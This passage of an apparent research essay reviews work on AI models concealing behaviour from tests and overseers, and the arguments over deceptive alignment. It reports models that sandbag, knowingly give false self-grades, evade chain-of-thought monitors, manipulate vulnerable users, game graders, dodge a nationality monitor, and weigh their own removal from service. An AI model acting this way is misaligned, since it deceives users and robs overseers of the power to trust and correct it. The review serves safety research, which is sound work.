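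A simplified calculation shows why so small a minority can matter. Suppose 98% of conversations are with independent users, who approve only of sensible advice, and 2% are with vulnerable users, who approve only of encouragement. A model that always gives sensible advice gets approval in 98% of conversations, and one that always encourages gets it in 2%. A model that gives each group what it approves of gets approval every time. Compared with always giving sensible advice, this raises the overall rate by only two points, but it raises the rate among vulnerable users from zero to 100%. If the network can tell the groups apart, good ratings from the majority don't discourage how it treats the minority. A smaller minority provides fewer examples, which may slow the learning but doesn't reverse it.

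The model scored about the same as before on standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear, probably because the tests didn't contain the cue. Independent users shaped the concealment by giving bad ratings to unwanted encouragement. The tests had no part in training, unlike the test in Ofria's experiment, which itself shaped the concealment. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it did improve the test scores. In another setting, the model had learned to lie about failed bookings. Using a second model to filter out conversations it judged harmful led the first to mislead users more subtly.

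Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied, although it had not done so in training. In the reasoning they describe, the model discussed the user rather than a test. It almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even if that meant misreading what the user had said. But it was often willing to manipulate the user for this supposed benefit. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, except that no attacker put it there. A learned response to the user's description would explain the replies. But when confronted, the model sometimes admitted tailoring them, so it may have represented some of what it was doing.

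### Models that reason about being tested

Language models can represent being tested, but they can also learn responses to cues without any such thought, and the same model may do both. This is easier to study in newer models because developers train them to write out a chain of thought, a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports tests run with OpenAI on two of its models, o3 and o4-mini. The 26 tests gave the models chances to act covertly, such as by lying, sabotaging work or deliberately doing badly. The researchers then trained the models to cite and apply written rules against secretly breaking instructions. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the rate at which the models wrote about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3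 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini.

The share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose more in an experimental reinforcement-learning run that trained only for capabilities, without safety training. It went from 2.0% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

In one test, o3 learned that it would not be released if it was found to have underperformed deliberately, and then had to grade a record of itself doing so. It sometimes answered honestly only because it had worked out that this was a test. In rare cases, it believed a claim that nobody could check its reasoning and knowingly gave a false grade. To find out whether such thoughts affected its behaviour, the researchers added or removed sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" in o3's reasoning. According to their summary on LessWrong, this changed how often it acted covertly.

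The reasoning therefore influenced the model's decision. But it may not have involved much understanding, because the sentence itself could work as a cue. A model that has often behaved well after writing "this might be a test" may do so again when a researcher inserts those words. Apollo Research also found that the models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the rise to 20.6% and identifies the run as part of o3's training. The figure comes from alignment tests, although the run included no training on such tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, but a broader habit rose on both kinds of test. The paper calls this habit metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond what the scenario says. Given an impossible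 programming task, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work. When it had to give a safety board a copy of some private answers, it reasoned about whether a "hidden evaluation" would compare the two versions.

The most likely explanation is that thinking about graders helped the model with its training tasks and then carried over to other tasks. But the model did not always behave better in tests when it thought about them more. In the test with the safety board, it took the misaligned action about as often at the end of the run as at the start.

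Schoen and Nitishinskaya also varied what was at stake. In both versions, they told the model that it was taking a test. In one, scoring above a threshold would block its release, and in the other, scoring below the threshold would block it. Over the course of training, reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the first version, where doing badly would help the model get released. If the mention of a test alone had triggered this reasoning, it would have increased in both versions. The model might still have learned a cruder response to any situation where success is penalized.

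The changes between this run and o3's release are harder to interpret. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started behaving well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the test where a good score would block release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming seems much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, although these came from different models.

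Because a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed the beliefs instead. They made two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

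grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (share when the developer favours them)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow across successive versions of o3 from a run without safety training, while the gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader stayed near zero. The researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise to finish a task. A late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

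A fixed response to a familiar cue doesn't explain this well, because the documents described what graders like but did not reward the model for writing code that way. The model had to connect a new fact about graders with its own choices. That requires some representation of a grader, though it doesn't show why the model pursues a high score. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can cheat without thinking about reward at all, for example if it has learned to mark every difficult software test as one to skip. Catching a model cheating is therefore not enough to show that it is pursuing reward.

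### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of reading its reasoning

All of these studies except the one with the invented documents rely on the model writing down what it is considering. That evidence is less dependable in one of the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

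OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, which would be the closest parallel to CycleGAN's maps. OpenAI's findings on evasion also come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. Following that instruction requires some representation of being watched, so a learned response to a cue is a poor explanation for the behavior. But the tests show what Astra can do when asked, and a model may have this ability even if concealment never benefited it in training. OpenAI is still investigating the decline, so Astra is a weaker example of unplanned concealment than the robot hand.

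Astra seems to notice tests often. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 20.6% from o3's training, because the models differ and the tests may too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a model merely writing about how someone will grade it from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the result.

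On most of OpenAI's measures, Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, OpenAI flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But it judged this from the model's chain of thought, where Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Tests that measure actions avoid this problem. OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off-limits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and says that it did not create training exercises to match it, so Astra is unlikely to have learned its response from this particular test. Astra could still have recognised the exercise as a test, and OpenAI advises reading its alignment results alongside the evidence that the model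 notices when it is being tested.

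## Does evolved concealment make deceptive alignment more likely?

The main argument for expecting deceptive alignment is about how neural networks learn and doesn't rely on evolution. Evolved concealment could still support some of the argument's premises. It could also weaken the case for deliberate deception, because it offers a simpler explanation for concealment that researchers find in trained models.

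### Hubinger's argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that ordinary training will by default lead to deceptively aligned models. The argument has five steps:

1. During training, a deceptively aligned model behaves just like an aligned one.
2. Behaviour in training therefore can't decide which of them developers end up with. The outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well.
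3. As training tasks become harder and more varied, a model will do well on them only if it understands what its developers want and how its training works.
4. In a model with that understanding, inductive biases favour some long-term goal of the model's own over a goal that matches what the developers want.
5. A model with such a goal will work out that it should behave well until training can no longer change it.

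Hubinger illustrates inductive bias with a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Either colour or shape is enough to tell them apart in training, but when the colours are swapped, the network always classifies by colour.

The claim that inductive biases favour a goal of the model's own is the hardest to establish. Hubinger says that researchers understand these biases poorly, so he argues for the claim assuming either high path dependence, where similar training runs can produce quite different models depending on what each learns along the way, or low path dependence, where they converge on much the same solution. There is some evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes generalised very differently, but networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then all arrive at the exact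 method. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence.

Either way, he compares three kinds of model, using an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who obey the Bible. Jesus obeys it because he already wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. A deceptively aligned model is like Blaise Pascal, who would rather be doing mathematics but obeys because he is afraid of hell.

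Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on how easily training can reach each kind of model. Early on, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In a game where the coin always lies at the right-hand edge of the screen, for example, it may learn to go right. To produce a model that has internalized the intended goal, which Hubinger calls a Jesus, training would have to perfect these substitutes before the model learns how its training works. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because the rough substitutes already earn most of the reward, and the model gains more at that stage from learning about the world than from refining them.

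To produce a Luther, training would have to replace the substitutes with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what its developers want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that learns to follow the first thing it sees. If it sees a person first, it keeps following that person, though it was supposed to follow its mother. Training would have to correct many such errors, and the model would lose reward for each one along the way.

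To produce a Pascal, training only has to make the model's existing goals long-term. A model that wants coins now will lose reward whenever its developers want something else. If it comes to want coins for all time, it has a reason to do what they want for the moment, and it can use its existing knowledge to work out what that is, so its reward rises at once. Training then stops pushing the goal to change, because nearly any long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour.

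Under low path dependence, the route doesn't matter, and Hubinger looks at simplicity and speed instead. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. Suppose that each extra bit of information makes a model half as likely. Then

P(deceptive) / P(aligned) = 2^(A − D)

where A is the number of bits in the simplest aligned goal and D the number in the simplest long-term goal of any kind. A difference of ten bits makes the deceptive model 1,024 times as likely. Hubinger doesn't know whether the real difference is closer to 10 bits or 10,000. He thinks developers could probably overcome the smaller figure, whereas the larger might require them to redesign training.

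Selecting for speed makes deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to what the developers want before it can act. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. Networks just large enough to fit their training data often perform worst on new data, so developers have good reason to build bigger ones, which have room for the extra reasoning. He also warns that the analysis is simplified and that real models will probably be "a complex mess" of the three kinds.

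### Which steps the artificial-life cases support

Ofria's programs support the idea that passing a behavioural test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. They got past two versions of his test with no intelligence at all. Concealment therefore does not require a threshold of intelligence, and developers can't rule it out just because their models aren't clever enough to outwit them.

Evolved concealment doesn't support the claim that inductive biases will favour deception. In Avida, programs that concealed outcompeted those that didn't, so there was no tie for such biases to break. Hubinger's deceptive and aligned models earn the same reward, so we can't infer from Avida how training would choose between them. The Avida programs and the Lausanne robots also had no long-term goals and did no instrumental reasoning, so they aren't evidence that training produces either.

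David Wheaton puts the chance of deceptive alignment in the first transformative AI at under 1%. He calls Ofria's experiment the only example he knows of in which this sort of misalignment arose by accident instead of by design. But he rightly points out that the result depended on a conflict between the test and the ordinary environment. If AI developers update a model on what happens in use, Wheaton expects those updates to push the same way as the original training. This is too optimistic, since users can reward behaviour that testers would penalise, as the simulated therapy users did.

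### Would the wrong goal come first?

Wheaton's main objection to deceptive alignment is about the order in which a model develops its abilities and goals. To scheme, a model must pursue goals, care about the distant future, understand what its developers want and know that it is in training. He thinks the understanding will come first. A language model reads an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it to act, so it will already have concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits. Training can then build the model's goals from those concepts, with no need for a separate goal.

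If the model misunderstands what the developers want, it will make mistakes, but it can't pretend to share their goal, because it believes it already does. Training can then correct the misunderstanding. In Wheaton's view, the danger arises when the model acquires a different long-term goal before it understands the intended one.

Like Wheaton, Hubinger expects a model to understand the training objective before its goals are settled, but he draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks scheming is the quickest way for the model to use that understanding. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to train a Luther, a model that aims to do whatever its developers want. Hubinger expects this to take a long series of corrections, while Wheaton thinks it will be fairly easy because developers can tell a language model in plain words what they want. Current models follow plain instructions well,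 which supports Wheaton's view, although a scheming model would also follow them during training.

Wheaton also argues that small training steps can't lead to scheming. Suppose that scheming adds a × h to a model's reward, where a measures how well the model understands its training and h measures how far ahead its goals reach. The gradient towards longer-term goals is then a, and the gradient towards better understanding is h. If a and h both start at zero, so do both gradients, and training doesn't push the model towards either change.

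But a model can learn about its training for other reasons. Reasoning about graders became more common during an o3 training run that included no safety training. When that happens, a is above zero in the formula, so training does favour longer-term goals.

However, the formula favors Hubinger's argument by assuming that every small extension of a goal helps. A model that cares about the next hour gains nothing by scheming if training will go on for months. Caring about the next two hours doesn't change this, and it may distract the model from its task. On these assumptions, training would discourage longer-term goals until they were long enough to make scheming worthwhile. Wheaton expects developers to train models for long-term goals eventually, but only after shorter tasks have given the models time to acquire the right goal.

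### Are there more ways to be a schemer?

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined both sides and estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would do well in training largely as a way of getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. His estimate assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, knows its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human, and that developers train it with the ordinary methods of that time.

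Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that if good behaviour in training is a good way to gain power, almost any long-term goal would motivate it. Far fewer goals would lead a model to behave equally well without scheming. The model might acquire a long-term goal by accident, or training might give it one because scheming improves its reward. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that training couldn't do the second in small steps, but he isn't confident enough to rule it out. He notes that people have had similar doubts about the evolution of eyes.

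However, scheming may not be a good strategy. Training might keep changing a model's goals however well it behaves, or scheming might never lead to enough power to justify the effort. A schemer also has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for opportunities to defect. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal. Schemers and aligned models both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer saves only the information needed to connect such a concept to its motives. This makes A − D small in the formula for simplicity.

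Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject counting arguments of this kind altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They show that the same reasoning would "prove" that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so the number of functions that get all the examples right has over 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, so if training chose among them at random, the network would not have learned to add.

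Networks can fit their training data without generalising. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately produced networks that matched the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Gradient descent normally finds a good solution even though these bad ones lie close by, so it evidently doesn't select at random from everything that fits the training data.

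Deep learning's success at generalising is a strong objection to simple counting. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers, because developers can see when a network fails on new data and have spent decades choosing methods that prevent such failures. A schemer would also do well on new data as long as it thought it was still being tested. The success of deep learning therefore shows that its biases favour solutions that generalise, which would include both an aligned model and a competent schemer.

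Belrose and Pope also object to the picture of a model as a planning engine with a slot for a goal. They think that a network learns many habits, each triggered by particular situations, and that a "goal" is only a convenient summary of its behaviour. They count Dennett among the philosophers who take this view. If they are right, it makes little sense to count the goals that could fill the slot, or to suppose, as Hubinger does, that training could extend the goal without changing anything else.

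They also point out that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically at a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested. The same bias should also discourage mindless responses to cues. The bias can't prevent such responses when they earn more reward, since the therapy model learned to treat 2% of its users differently. But it could matter a good deal when a consistent model and an inconsistent one earn the same reward, as in Hubinger's argument.

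*Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue held in late 2023 and published about a year later, adds a complaint about the standard of evidence. Alex Turner accepts that language models sometimes plan and can deceive, but he sees no good reason to expect one to pursue the same hidden goal in every task, plotting even while it helps with somebody's homework. He says it isn't enough for this theory to be "consistent with observations", because the theory that all models will talk only about Shrek from 2025 is also consistent with them. He thinks that arguments from evolution provide almost no evidence for hidden goals, and that human learning within a lifetime provides a little.

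The other speaker thinks a language model may well use the same planning machinery for many tasks, and considers this weak evidence for a more consistent planner. Newer results partly support that view. Later versions of o3 adapted to what they believed graders wanted in both programming tasks and honesty tests, which suggests a motive that carries over between tasks. But that motive was to please the grader, and nothing in those experiments required a goal that outlasted training.

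### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to compare these possibilities without assuming that a model has one clear goal. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which can be anything in the network that influences what it does. It then asks which patterns cause their own selection. The answer depends on a causal graph of what an action in training can lead to. Simplified to a single line, it looks like this:

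action → result of the task → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

A pattern gains influence in deployment if the actions it causes earn reward and the developers then release the AI. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), in which Mallen restates this model, describes three families of motives that could gain influence about equally well. Schemers pursue influence in deployment as a means to something else, such as long-term power. Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Kludges are mixtures of motives aimed at things earlier in the chain, which happen to add up to highly rewarded behaviour. A kludge might include a liking for flattery and a habit of writing code that passes one particular test.

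A mindless response to a cue is one of the kludges. It makes the model act in a certain way under certain conditions without representing any of the later steps in the graph, even though those steps are why it is in the network. Ofria's programs responded to cues in the same way, but the last steps in their graph were surviving and leaving descendants.

All three families can behave identically in training, so selection by behaviour doesn't determine which of them emerges. Hubinger starts from the same point, but Mallen is less inclined to expect schemers. Schemers and fitness-seekers both have the advantage of one simple aim that works in every situation. But a schemer also has reasoning for when to stop seeking fitness because something else would serve its goal better. If training never uses that reasoning, it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

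A simple aim also has to take less information to specify than a kludge of separate responses to tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each response to a particular kind of test takes 10 bits to specify, while a general aim of passing tests takes 200 bits, plus 2 more for each kind of test. The general aim then takes fewer bits once there are more than 25 kinds. But the aim doesn't specify how to pass each kind of test. If adding that information raises the extra bits per kind from 2 to 9, the general aim takes fewer bits only once there are more than 200 kinds. Varied tests therefore favour general motives over separate responses to cues, but perhaps only when there are many kinds of test.

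In a post comparing kinds of reward-seeker, Anders and Alex think reinforcement learning most favours models that care only about reward in the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). They suggest that models might learn to care about later reward in earlier training, and keep this motive if reinforcement learning doesn't select strongly against it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in current models as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

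Mallen has since said that he should have been clearer about what the model leaves out. Most importantly, it ignores what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which he thinks might be the main influence on them. He also expects AIs to influence one another once they share memories and work together for long periods, much as culture shapes people in ways their genes don't explain. An AI could then acquire a long-term goal that training never selected. A mindless response to a cue can't change this way by itself, because it involves no thought about motives.

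### Why evolved concealment can count against deliberate deception

Suppose researchers find that a model behaves better in tests than in use. The probability that it is deliberately deceiving them depends on the alternative explanations, as the following invented numbers show.

Before looking at the model's behaviour, the researchers give a 5% chance to strategic deception, 20% to a learned cue response and 75% to neither. If the model is strategic, they have a 90% chance of seeing concealment, since a very good schemer may hide even that. With a cue response, the chance is 60%. With neither, it is 2%, mostly from errors in the experiment. Multiplying each prior by the chance of the observation and dividing by the total, 0.18, gives the new probabilities:

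| Explanation | Prior | Chance of seeing concealment | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 25% |
| Learned cue response | 20% | 0.6 | 0.120 | 67% |
| Neither | 75% | 0.02 | 0.015 | 8% |

Now suppose that the researchers haven't thought of cue responses and assign that 20% to "neither", which then has a prior of 95%. The probability of strategic deception comes out as

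0.045 / (0.045 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 70%

The same observation looks nearly three times as damning to people who overlook the most likely explanation, that selection produced the concealment without any strategy. Ofria's programs show that this can happen in a selected system, which makes concealment weaker evidence of strategic deception. It is still evidence, because it raises the probability from 5% to 25%.

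The result is sensitive to how common cue responses are. If their prior is 5% instead of 20%, with the rest going to "neither", the probability of strategic deception rises to 48%. If it is 40%, the probability falls to 15%. We can't use Ofria's experiment to choose the right prior for neural networks, because ordinary training lacks the off-test benefit his programs had. The therapy model is better evidence, since gradient descent produced its response, but a few such cases aren't enough to calculate a rate.

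*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. Most ape-language researchers failed to rule out the mundane possibility that the animals made signs more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Researchers in both fields can easily take behaviour that fits an exciting hypothesis as support for it without asking whether a mundane one predicts the same behaviour.

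If schemers and aligned models behave alike in tests, good behaviour in tests can't lower the probability of scheming much. Turner adds that the theory's supporters can't use behavioural tests as strong evidence for it either. That is true of ordinary tests, but tests designed so that the explanations predict different behaviour can provide stronger evidence.

### Observations that would tell them apart

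A learned cue response depends on features that appeared in training, while a strategic model's behavior depends on its beliefs about its situation. Researchers can therefore change those features while keeping the model's beliefs fixed, or the reverse. The table includes reward-seekers, the best-known kind of fitness-seeker, because they can also conceal things deliberately without a goal beyond training.

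| Change to the test | Learned cue response | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove familiar cues, but let the model infer from a description that this is a test | Concealment mostly stops | Concealment continues | Concealment continues |
| Keep the cues, but convince the model that nobody will grade or select it | Concealment continues | Concealment probably stops | Concealment probably stops |
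| Convince the model that its developers will delete it after training, whatever it does | Concealment continues | Concealment continues | Most schemers lose their reason to conceal |

Suppose that the researchers from the earlier example remove the familiar cues and describe the test in new words. They expect a 70% chance of concealment if the model is strategic, 5% if it has a cue response and 2% if neither is true. If they still see concealment, the probability of strategic deception rises from 25% to 83%. If they don't, it falls to 9%. They would learn more from this one test than from many repetitions of the original.

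Real results would be less clear. A cue response may generalise to descriptions that resemble the old cues, and a strategic model may not believe what researchers tell it. Redwood Research also notes that some fitness-seekers might act as if they were in training, however strong the evidence against it, because this was rewarded during training. A schemer that wants AIs in general to gain power might keep behaving well even if it expected to be deleted. The experiments with invented documents about graders already vary what a model believes to separate reward-seeking from obedience. To detect scheming, researchers would also have to vary what the model believes will happen after training.

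### Could a cue response lead to deliberate deception?

If mindless concealment could develop into scheming, evolved concealment would directly make deceptive alignment more likely, as well as affecting how to interpret the evidence. A model with a cue response already has an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Later training could connect this signal to the model's planning, which might take fewer changes than building both from scratch.

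On the other hand, a cue response that already earns full reward leaves nothing for the gradient to improve. In the earlier example where a grader checked half of the tasks, a model that exploited only the unchecked ones averaged 0.8. A model that deliberately worked out which tasks the grader would check would earn the same, so training would not push the cue response toward deliberate deception.

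That changes if the developers remove the cue. If the first model then treats every task as unchecked, its average falls to 0.5, while a model that can still infer which tasks are checked keeps its 0.8. Repeatedly changing the cues could favour understanding over habit. It could also favour honesty, which earns 0.6 throughout and may be much easier to learn. Hubinger similarly guesses that if developers catch a deceptive model and try to train the deception away, it will probably become more cautious about when to defect instead of becoming honest.

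*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how reinforcement learning affects a weak tendency to behave differently under oversight. The researchers first trained the language model Kimi K2.6 to have traits that they thought ordinary training might produce. These were wanting to help as many people as possible over time, following rules for the sake of their consequences, and knowing how oversight works. None of this training included examples of the model behaving well only when watched.

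They then trained the model in three settings where a company rule required it to serve some users badly. As a sales agent, for example, it had to recommend an expensive plan to people who needed only the free one. They rewarded it for doing the task well and following the rule. The model learned from a file that someone was monitoring the session, which was true of every training session. A model that always followed the rule would therefore earn the same reward as one that followed it only when watched.

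The researchers measured the "oversight flip", the rate at which the model followed the rule when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored.

| Setting | Oversight flip before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending the expensive plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skipping code checks for free users | 1 point | 61 points |
| Sending sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

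These are averages over four runs that varied a good deal. In the code setting, one run barely changed. When the trained model followed the rule under monitoring, its written reasoning nearly always described compliance as a means to an end. In an example from before reinforcement learning, the model weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the harm to future users if a reviewer had the model taken out of service.

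This supports Hubinger's claim that reward can't distinguish between two models that behave the same in training. It also suggests that what a model is like before training can determine which of the two results. A control version without the implanted motives went through the same reinforcement learning. In two settings, it behaved the same whether or not it was monitored. In the other, its behaviour differed somewhat, but because it was following the rule, not because it was reasoning about oversight.

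However, the study doesn't show a mindless response becoming deliberate, because the model with the implanted motives already reasoned about oversight before reinforcement learning, in most of the monitored sessions where it obeyed the rule. Training made that existing strategy more common. The control model comes closer to testing the stepping-stone idea. In the sales setting, it started with an oversight flip of 35 points, mostly without strategic reasoning, and training did not turn it into a schemer. This counts slightly against the idea, although 20 training steps may have been too few and the study didn't vary the cue to make understanding more useful.

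The trained model responded to more than one fixed cue. Its behaviour carried over to the other settings, to differently named files and to instructions that mentioned monitoring in a plain sentence. But it didn't carry over to a test of self-preservation, which involved summarising a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. The model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards.

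Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the implanted traits because they expected those traits to lead to this behaviour, and they worded the tasks to bring out reasoning about oversight. The company rules also said that a violation could halt the model's deployment, which gave the model a reason to consider whether it was being overseen. In some runs, the oversight flip shrank again as training continued, so longer training might have produced a model that always followed the rule.

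## Is concealment without thought less dangerous or easier to catch?

Mindless concealment seems like a smaller problem than scheming because a model that conceals without thought can't prepare for a new test, which a schemer may anticipate. This difference helps only if someone runs a new test, and developers who then train the model to pass it may only teach the model to hide from that test as well.

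### The exchange under Apollo Research's post

In 2023, Aidan O'Gara raised this issue in a comment on Apollo Research's post about strategic deception. His own experiments, reported in *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara 2023), had been about open lying. Language models played a game in which one player murders the others, and the survivors discuss each murder and vote on whom to banish. The killers often denied the murder and accused someone else. When GPT-3 Curie played the innocent players, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and only 70% of the time after one.

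In a comment on Apollo Research's post, O'Gara argued that unintended deception matters too. Ofria's organisms and the robot hand suggested to him that AI systems can learn to mislead their overseers systematically without being aware of it. Definitions that require intention exclude such cases. He imagined a powerful model that sincerely believes that giving it power is the best way to carry out its designers' wishes. The belief might be false, but models that held it would be more likely to gain power.

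Two of the post's authors replied, each speaking only for themselves. One expected the problem to shrink as models become more capable, because they will understand what people want and rarely mislead them systematically by accident. This author also thought it would be very hard for unintended deception to cause a catastrophe while people are actively looking for signs of it. Once a model understands its situation well enough to evade oversight, it may realise what it is doing, and then the deception "either stops or becomes intentional". The author held this view only weakly. The other expected unintended deception to cause visible failures earlier, making them easier to fix and probably less catastrophic.

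O'Gara asked what would remain if researchers found a way to make models honest. Many tobacco executives sincerely believe that their work is morally justified, and many soldiers on both sides of a battle sincerely believe that they are fighting for justice. But people who don't believe the work is justified seldom reach the top of a tobacco company. Selection can therefore put people with harmful false beliefs in power even if nobody lies. An author from Apollo agreed, but thought this problem much easier to solve than dishonesty, because developers would probably find out if honest AIs believed that bad goals were justified, and would then give them less power.

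Developers can catch a model that honestly reports a false belief if they can tell that the belief is false. A model that honestly reports a plan to harm people will alarm them, but one that sincerely but wrongly claims to be reliable enough to work unsupervised may persuade them, especially if its work is hard to check. The simulated therapy model suggests that a model can also think about what it is doing and still deceive people unintentionally, since it usually justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

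The prediction that failures will show earlier has better support, since a behaviour without foresight can't be timed for a good opportunity. But the behaviour may still be rare. Suppose a cue occurs in one conversation in a million and always triggers a harmful reply. A test on 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including the cue, while a service handling 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 harmful replies daily. The failure shows early, but only someone who examines real use and can recognise the harm will notice it.

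### Deception without deceptive thoughts

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) argues that training a model never to think about deceiving anyone would not solve the underlying problem. If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its aims, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find a way to exploit this one.

Soares illustrates this with an invented story about an AI that sends lists of experiments to a laboratory. Human operators review the longer lists, which causes delays, and sometimes discard one. The AI doesn't remember the discarded lists. From the delays it does remember, it infers that an even longer list has more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. It tries to find out what causes the delays, but its training blocks any thought about getting around the operators, so the attempt keeps stalling.

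Another part of the AI detects the stall and translates the problem into a network of points and connections, a format it has often used for strategy games. It searches the network and finds that it should send about a dozen short requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has now timed its long request to avoid careful inspection. Each step was a generally useful problem-solving method, and none contained a thought that training would have blocked.

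The story also suggests that deception may not give an early warning. The AI could develop all of these methods gradually on harmless tasks and first combine them to deceive someone once they are well developed. Developers could block thoughts about deception with little loss of usefulness, but removing the AI's ability to look at a problem from a different angle would severely limit what it could do.

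Soares's AI still works out how to mislead its operators. The abstract network represents the operators and how carefully each tends to check the AI's output. A detector that recognises only familiar deceptive thoughts would miss the plan, but an investigator who knew what the network's points stood for could find it.

In *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, Jozdien argues that if training penalises deceptive thoughts but still rewards results that are easier to get by misleading people, it favours behaviour that misleads people without such thoughts. After release, a capable AI could also try different approaches until one works, and that approach may happen to mislead somebody. A detector of deceptive thoughts would then find nothing, because the AI found the approach by trial and error instead of planning. A reader of the post suggests imagining that Ofria had tested his programs for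 features that usually go with slow copying, instead of testing their speed. The programs would presumably have evolved those features and copied fast anyway.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a similar case in which other researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read the summaries and decided who got a loan. The researchers deliberately rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still let the second copy identify whom to reject. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a reflex, since the task was so narrow, but say further investigation is needed to tell.

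Researchers can find a reflex without looking for deceptive thoughts, because it is still a mechanism. They could change only the nationality in a loan application, see whether the summary becomes harsher, and trace the difference through the network. The same approach would have exposed the programs that stopped copying on Ofria's fixed inputs. But it wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, whose trick needed no special trigger and could be caught only by measuring whether the hand was holding the object.

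### What a deception detector would have to detect

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of deception in animals to AI. The robot hand is added here to their examples.

| Kind of deception | Examples | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
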